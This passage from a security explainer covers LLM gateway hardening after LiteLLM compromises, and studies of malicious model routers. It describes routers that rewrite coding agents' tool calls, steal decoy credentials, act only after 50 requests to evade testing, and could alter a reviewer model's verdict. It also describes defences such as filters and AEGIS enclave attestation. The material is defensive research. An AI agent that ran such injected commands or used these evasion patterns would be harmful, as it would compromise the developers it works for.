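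The March malware is the clearest case for storing provider keys in the gateway. It ran mainly on developers' and build machines, where passthrough would have left a provider key for it to find. If those machines had held only keys to a gateway on a private network, the thieves would have gained much less.

### Keeping the administration page private

Agents need to send model requests to the gateway but not to create keys or change providers, so a company can put the management functions on a separate network address that only administrators can reach. It should also replace the default master key and never give the master key to an agent.

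OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) recommends restricting network access to any gateway that can't yet be updated to fix the `Host` header flaw. Another option is to have a server in front of the gateway reject requests with an unexpected `Host` header. Either measure would make the flaw harder for strangers to exploit.

A private network wouldn't stop an attacker who controls one of the company's agents, because the agent has to reach the gateway's key check, where the SQL injection flaw was. Private access gives a company more time to install a fix, but the company still needs to install it.

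### Fixing the destinations

Binding each provider key to an address that callers can't change guards against flaws like CVE-2026-59823, but administrators can still misdirect credentials. LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints, which are separate from passthrough as a way of handling keys, forward requests to an address chosen by an administrator. Shriki found that LiteLLM doesn't check these addresses, so someone with administrative access could use them to steal the gateway's own cloud credentials. LiteLLM doesn't consider this a vulnerability and hasn't changed it. Administrators do need to choose destinations, but anyone could get administrative access to the gateways with a default master key.

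The company can therefore also restrict destinations from outside the gateway, with an egress rule that lets the server reach only its model providers, approved tool servers and database, and blocks the cloud metadata address. This rule would apply even if an attacker changed the gateway's settings. It might also have stopped the malware from sending out what it found. In both attacks, the malware sent stolen data to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own, which a gateway has no reason to contact.

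### Moving the keys to another store

A company can keep provider keys in an encrypted store on another system instead of in the gateway's database, and let the gateway request them when needed. Someone who copied the database, perhaps through the SQL injection flaw, would then find no provider keys. If the keys have to stay in the database, encrypting them helps only if the decryption key is stored somewhere else.

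This doesn't protect against an intruder who can run code as the gateway. The store will give the keys to the gateway, so it will give them to the intruder too. But the store can record each request, and an alert could warn the company if a gateway that normally fetches four keys requests 40. The company can limit the damage by letting each gateway fetch only the keys it uses.

An administrator can also cut off the gateway's access to the store. This stops further theft, but any key the intruder has already copied keeps working until someone revokes it at the provider.

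### Dividing keys between gateways

A company could run four gateways for four departments, each with its own provider keys. If an intruder broke into one, the other three departments' keys would still be safe. The company could also give experimental agents a separate gateway, with a small budget at the provider, so that a mistake there wouldn't expose the keys for its main products.

For this to work, the departments need separate provider accounts or keys. If all four gateways store the same OpenAI key, an attacker who breaks into any one of them can get it. The gateways also need different master keys.

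Separate gateways have the same flaws if they run the same software. A poisoned release would affect all four if they updated automatically on the same morning. Updating one gateway first and watching its network traffic for a few days would reduce this risk. But the company still has to maintain four systems, and neglected systems often miss security fixes.

### Updating without installing the next poisoned version

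Both malicious releases disappeared from PyPI in less than three hours. PyPI suggests setting installation tools to ignore any version less than three days old, which would have prevented direct installation of a malicious version from PyPI in March and in October. A lock file, which lists exact versions and fingerprints of their files, prevents unexpected changes between planned updates. A company can also specify a Docker image by its fingerprint instead of a label such as `main-stable`.

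Waiting also delays security fixes, including fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with software that checks for known vulnerabilities, and notes that two common update tools skip the waiting period for security fixes. An administrator can read the notice for an urgent fix and install that version by hand.

LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after March so that customers could check where they came from. But LiteLLM says its own system built and signed the malicious October release, so the signature alone wouldn't have revealed the attack. The build records might have, because Help Net Security reports that they named a source repository that differed from LiteLLM's by one hyphen. A program that compares the repository with the expected name would detect this more reliably than a person.

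In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key for its releases, so attackers have one less secret to steal. It also plans to give organizations fixes for the most serious flaws through a private registry before making them public, arguing that AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Customers with access will have time to update, but users of the public version will remain vulnerable until the public release without knowing about the flaw.

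### Replacing keys quickly

In October, companies had about four and a half hours from when their credentials were stolen to when the attacker is first known to have tested them. A company could have replaced its most important keys in that time, but only if it knew where they were and who could change them. LiteLLM discovered the malicious release more than an hour after publishing it, so a customer who waited for the announcement would have had closer to three hours.

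A list of each gateway's provider keys, tool credentials, database password, master key and cloud role, prepared in advance, would save time after a break-in. The company should replace the provider keys and cloud credentials first because they work from other computers. It must fix the gateway or move to a clean server before adding new keys, or the intruder can steal those too. Updating the software isn't enough because it doesn't disable credentials that have already been stolen.

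The company should also look for new accounts and gateway keys that an intruder may have created. An unfamiliar administrator key could let the intruder regain access even after the company has replaced every provider key.

LiteLLM's staff knew in May that they needed to revoke the master key, and they removed the file that contained it, but they didn't check that the key no longer worked. An administrator can check this by making one harmless call with the old key and confirming that the server refuses it.

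## Third-party model routers and AEGIS: when the gateway's operator is not trusted

A gateway's operator can read its traffic at any time, without having to break in as the attackers who targeted LiteLLM did. This matters little when a company runs its own gateway, but many developers use a third-party router, an outside operator's gateway that forwards calls to several providers. With a router, developers need only one account instead of one for each provider, and the router can switch to another provider when one fails.

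Price and access also attract customers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes vendors who sell access to American models at deep discounts to developers in mainland China, where these models are otherwise restricted or unavailable. A customer may know only a vendor's web address and prices.

### What the operator can read and change

Like any gateway that terminates TLS, a router handles prompts, tool results and answers in readable form, whoever owns the provider key. Its operator can also change the answers. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the model responds with a tool call that runs the project's tests. A dishonest router could replace the command:

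```
provider ---> router    tool call: run the project's tests
router ---> agent       tool call: run the operator's command
```

The agent then runs the operator's command with the developer's permissions. A prompt injection has to get the model to do something harmful, but a router changes the answer after the model has finished, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would give no protection against this attack.

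The agent can't tell the altered answer from a genuine one. TLS protects the router's connections to the agent and to the provider separately, so it can't show that the answer the agent receives is the one the provider sent. A provider could add a digital signature to each answer, but *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found no provider that protects answers all the way to the customer. Asking the model whether it sent the command wouldn't help, because the question and the reply would pass through the same router.

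A request may also pass through several routers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that each can read the request, but the customer usually configures only the first. An honest router that buys its access from a dishonest one can't detect changes the dishonest one makes either.

Some resellers supply a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one service sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. The paper suggests running a benchmark in at least three separate sessions and treating large differences in accuracy between them as a warning. This could expose a router that keeps switching models, but it would probably miss a single altered tool call.

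### Testing 428 routers

Liu and colleagues measured how often routers abuse their position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog article based on the study's full text, describes four steps for each router:

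1. The researchers opened an account and obtained a key.
2. They ran a coding agent through the router in a sandbox, on tasks that involved shell commands, software installation and file changes.
3. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified them as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

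The researchers also let decoy credentials pass through the routers and watched for anyone using them. They found these abuses:

| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a decoy AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a decoy key | 0 | 1 |

So nine routers altered tool calls. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, say that 18 routers abused credentials. The original abstract counts the 17 routers separately from the one that took the cryptocurrency, so the total is 18 only if that one wasn't also among the 17.

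The true numbers could be higher. The researchers could detect a stolen credential only when it was used, so they would have missed a router that copied one and saved it for later. Two of the nine routers that inserted code did so only under certain conditions. One inserted no code during the first 50 requests, so a customer who tried it with ten would have seen nothing wrong. The other acted only on certain programming projects, and only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Other routers may insert code only under conditions that the tests never met.

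The figures don't show that paid routers are safer than free ones. If about 4% of paid routers used stolen credentials, the same rate as free ones, a sample of 28 would still include none that did so about three times in ten. The figures are also weak evidence about large commercial services, because the study excluded enterprise and invitation-only routers and drew most of its sample from Chinese-language markets and communities.

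In another experiment, Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys. Other people found them and added them to routes that served real users. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys, along with 99 credentials from 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a dishonest operator could have run commands on the developers' machines. The developers probably didn't know their traffic went through the decoys.

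### Checking answers on the developer's machine

A developer can check tool calls before running them. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked downloads from unlisted domains and installs of unlisted software packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, for example by using a domain on the list, every sample got through.

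Fu and colleagues tested a similar filter on a wider range of attacks, including ones that put bugs into the developer's code, which a list of domains and packages can't detect. The filter blocked only 31–44% of the attacks. Without added protection, four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked none. Even Claude Code's plan mode, which is meant to be read-only, blocked none, because it relies on instructions to the model and the altered tool call didn't come from the model.

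A second model that reviewed each tool call blocked 39–64% of the calls the router had altered, depending on the model and how well the router disguised the change. Fu and colleagues connected these reviewers directly to their providers. If a review also goes through the router, the router can change the verdict.

A developer might not notice an attack from the quality of the agent's work. Fu and colleagues found that altering one answer reduced the share of tasks completed by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because the study used only three programming tasks, but they show that an agent can run a malicious command and still finish its task.

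Signed answers would be a stronger defence. Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the customer, so that the agent could reject any altered answer. Providers would have to cooperate, and signing wouldn't protect secrets in the prompt, because the router reads the prompt before the provider does.

### How AEGIS works

AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues propose, needs no change at the provider. It keeps the router but moves the code that handles messages into an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The operator controls the host machine but can't read or change what is inside the enclave. Sign-in, the choice of provider account, billing and administration stay on the host.

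A customer first needs to know what code the enclave runs. The operator publishes the source code and instructions for building it. The customer, or the customer's coding agent, reviews the code, builds it and calculates its measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters the program. The operator also has to record each release in a public log, which makes it hard to secretly give one customer a different version.

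The enclave then proves that it is running this code through attestation. A small program on the customer's machine, the verifier, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns a document signed by the hardware platform, containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate. The verifier checks four things:

- The signature is genuine, and the enclave isn't in debugging mode, which could expose its contents.
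- The measurement matches the code that the customer reviewed.
- The random number is the one the verifier just sent, so the operator can't reuse an old document.
- The certificate belongs to the current connection, so the operator can't show one enclave's document and then connect the customer to another machine.

If any check fails, the verifier sends neither the prompt nor the gateway key. Some other enclave gateways give the customer a signed receipt only after the answer, when a dishonest operator could already have read the prompt. If the answer is streamed, an agent may also run a tool call before the answer finishes and the receipt arrives.

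After the checks, a request takes this route:

```
agent ---> enclave       prompt + gateway key (encrypted)
enclave ---> host        gateway key + model name
host ---> enclave        provider's name + provider key
enclave ---> provider    same prompt + provider key (encrypted)
provider ---> enclave    answer (encrypted)
enclave ---> agent       same answer (encrypted)
enclave ---> host        token counts, status, time taken
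```

The host chooses a provider by name but can't supply a web address. The enclave looks up the name in a list that is part of the reviewed code, and rejects any name that isn't there. If the operator could enter an address, the enclave might send the prompt in readable form to the operator's server.

Xie and colleagues call this design a "faithful passthrough", meaning that the enclave forwards the prompt and the answer unchanged. The term does not refer to passing through the agent's key. AEGIS uses credential injection, with the enclave adding the provider key.

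AEGIS doesn't hide the provider keys from the operator, who owns the accounts and stores the keys on the host. Someone who broke into the host could steal them, just as they could from an ordinary gateway.

### Results

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS on Nitro Enclaves, an AWS service that isolates a virtual machine from the server hosting it. They tried four kinds of attack on an ordinary router and on AEGIS:

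| Effect of the attack | Ordinary router | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a different command | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent installs a different software package | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The router changes answers only under chosen conditions | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The operator copies secrets from the traffic | Succeeds | Blocked |

All four attacks require readable messages, so AEGIS doesn't have to recognize each one. The researchers also captured traffic on the host while an answer was streaming and found only encrypted data. They ran these tests on their own system, but anyone can follow the argument for why the attacks fail, which doesn't depend on how many samples they tried.

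The AEGIS code that handles messages is 851 lines long. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the most similar open-source gateway has 10,434. The other gateway is larger because it also chooses providers and handles payments inside its enclave. AEGIS customers still have to trust more than the 851 lines, since the enclave also contains a base system and supporting tools. Xie and colleagues expect the wider community to review these shared parts once.

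To test whether a coding agent could do the customer's review, they planted ten faults in separate copies of the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. One of the faults Codex missed concerned where the enclave sends messages, which is the sort of fault a dishonest operator would want. A fault that an operator tried to disguise might also be harder to find than the planted ones. The reviewing agent should connect directly to its provider, because a malicious router could rewrite a report that the router's code is unsafe.

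In tests with a local stand-in for the provider, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the protection accounts for 2 milliseconds of the delay. By comparison, real providers took about a second to answer. The delay grows with message size, to 52 milliseconds for 1 MB and 183 milliseconds for 4 MB, so it is more likely to be noticeable when an agent sends many large images. Each new connection also takes 12 milliseconds to verify.

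### What the customer still has to trust

AEGIS depends on sound hardware. The customer has to trust AWS to isolate the enclave and sign only truthful attestation documents. Researchers have broken other kinds of enclave by exploiting processor flaws or by watching for signs of what the protected code was doing. Xie and colleagues exclude such attacks from their claims.

The provider must also be honest, because it receives the prompt in readable form. If the model produces a harmful tool call, perhaps because of a prompt injection, AEGIS will deliver it unchanged. One of the three services used in the tests was OpenRouter, a commercial router that, like any other router, can read and change messages. A customer who wants protection all the way to the model's provider should therefore check the enclave's list of destinations for routers.

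Another gap is that the operator owns the provider account. If the provider stores past requests and lets the account owner read them, the operator could read the prompts there without accessing the enclave. A customer could choose a provider that doesn't store requests or, if the provider allows it, turn off storage in the request. The operator couldn't reverse that instruction, since the enclave forwards the request unchanged.

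Attestation proves which code is running but can't prove that the code is harmless. If the customer's review misses a fault, the verifier will approve the faulty enclave every time. Each new version of the enclave's code needs another review, but the operator can change the billing or sign-in software on the host without one.

Even when everything works, the operator can see the size and timing of each encrypted message, the provider and account used, and the number of tokens. Xie and colleagues cite research in which an eavesdropper reconstructed parts of an AI assistant's streamed answers from the lengths of the encrypted pieces. A router's operator is better placed to do this, because it handles every connection and can collect training examples from the same provider. The enclave could pad the pieces to equal lengths, but the prototype doesn't. Turning off streaming would hide the length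 of each piece, but not the length of the whole answer.

The operator can also refuse service or overcharge, since the billing records stay on the host. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, address overcharging by calculating the price inside the enclave and signing the result. The calculation uses the token counts that the provider reports and rates that the customer has approved:

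charge = (input rate × uncached input tokens + cached rate × cached input tokens + output rate × output tokens) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens. At illustrative rates per million tokens of $3 for uncached input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, it costs about 1.6 cents. A router that ignored the cache discount would charge 3.75 cents, and the customer could prove the error from the signed record.

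None of this protects customers of a router that doesn't use an enclave, and a reseller who profits from stolen credentials has no reason to install one. AEGIS can help an honest operator prove that it can't read its customers' messages. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, which is harder than detecting attacks. A customer who buys directly from the provider avoids the problem but gives up the router's convenience.

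### Hiding messages prevents inspection

The operator of a gateway may have good reasons to read messages. Redpanda's gateway, for example, can block prompts that contain personal data and keep a copy of each conversation for investigations. With AEGIS, the operator loses some of these controls:

| Control | Can the operator use it with AEGIS? |
|---|---|
| Budget or rate limit | Yes, from token counts and the number of calls |
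| List of permitted models | Yes, if the enclave reports the model's name correctly |
| Blocking or masking personal data | No |
| Checking tool calls and tool results | No |
| Keeping the text of conversations | No |

If an agent puts a customer's medical history in a prompt, the operator can't see it and so can't stop it from reaching the provider.

One solution is to put the filter in the enclave. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes running an OpenClaw agent and its content filter in a Nitro enclave, which attested that the filter had checked each answer. The checks and answers took 25–38% longer in the enclave. The attestation proved only that the filter had run, and one of the filters tested missed 46% of unsafe content. That filter also sent text to a model on OpenRouter, so the text left the enclave. To hide messages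 from outsiders, the filter's model would have to run inside an enclave too.

Adding a filter also makes the enclave's code longer and harder to review. If the filter masks personal data, the customer can no longer check the code by confirming that messages come out exactly as they went in. If the rules are part of the code, every rule change requires a new review. Wang and Tian avoid this for provider and price rules by sending those rules to the enclave as signed data, so the code stays the same when the rules change.

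If the operator could add any rule to the content filter and see which requests it refused, the operator could block prompts that mention a certain company and learn who was discussing that company. Wang and Tian's enclave allows only the providers and routes that both the operator and the customer have approved. Content filter rules would need similar approval from both, and the enclave would also have to hide the reason for each refusal from the operator.

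A company that wants to inspect its agents' messages but hide them from an outside router can check each prompt at its own gateway and then send it to the router's enclave. The verifier could run on that gateway instead of on every developer's machine, so the company would need to review each version of the enclave's code only once for all its agents.
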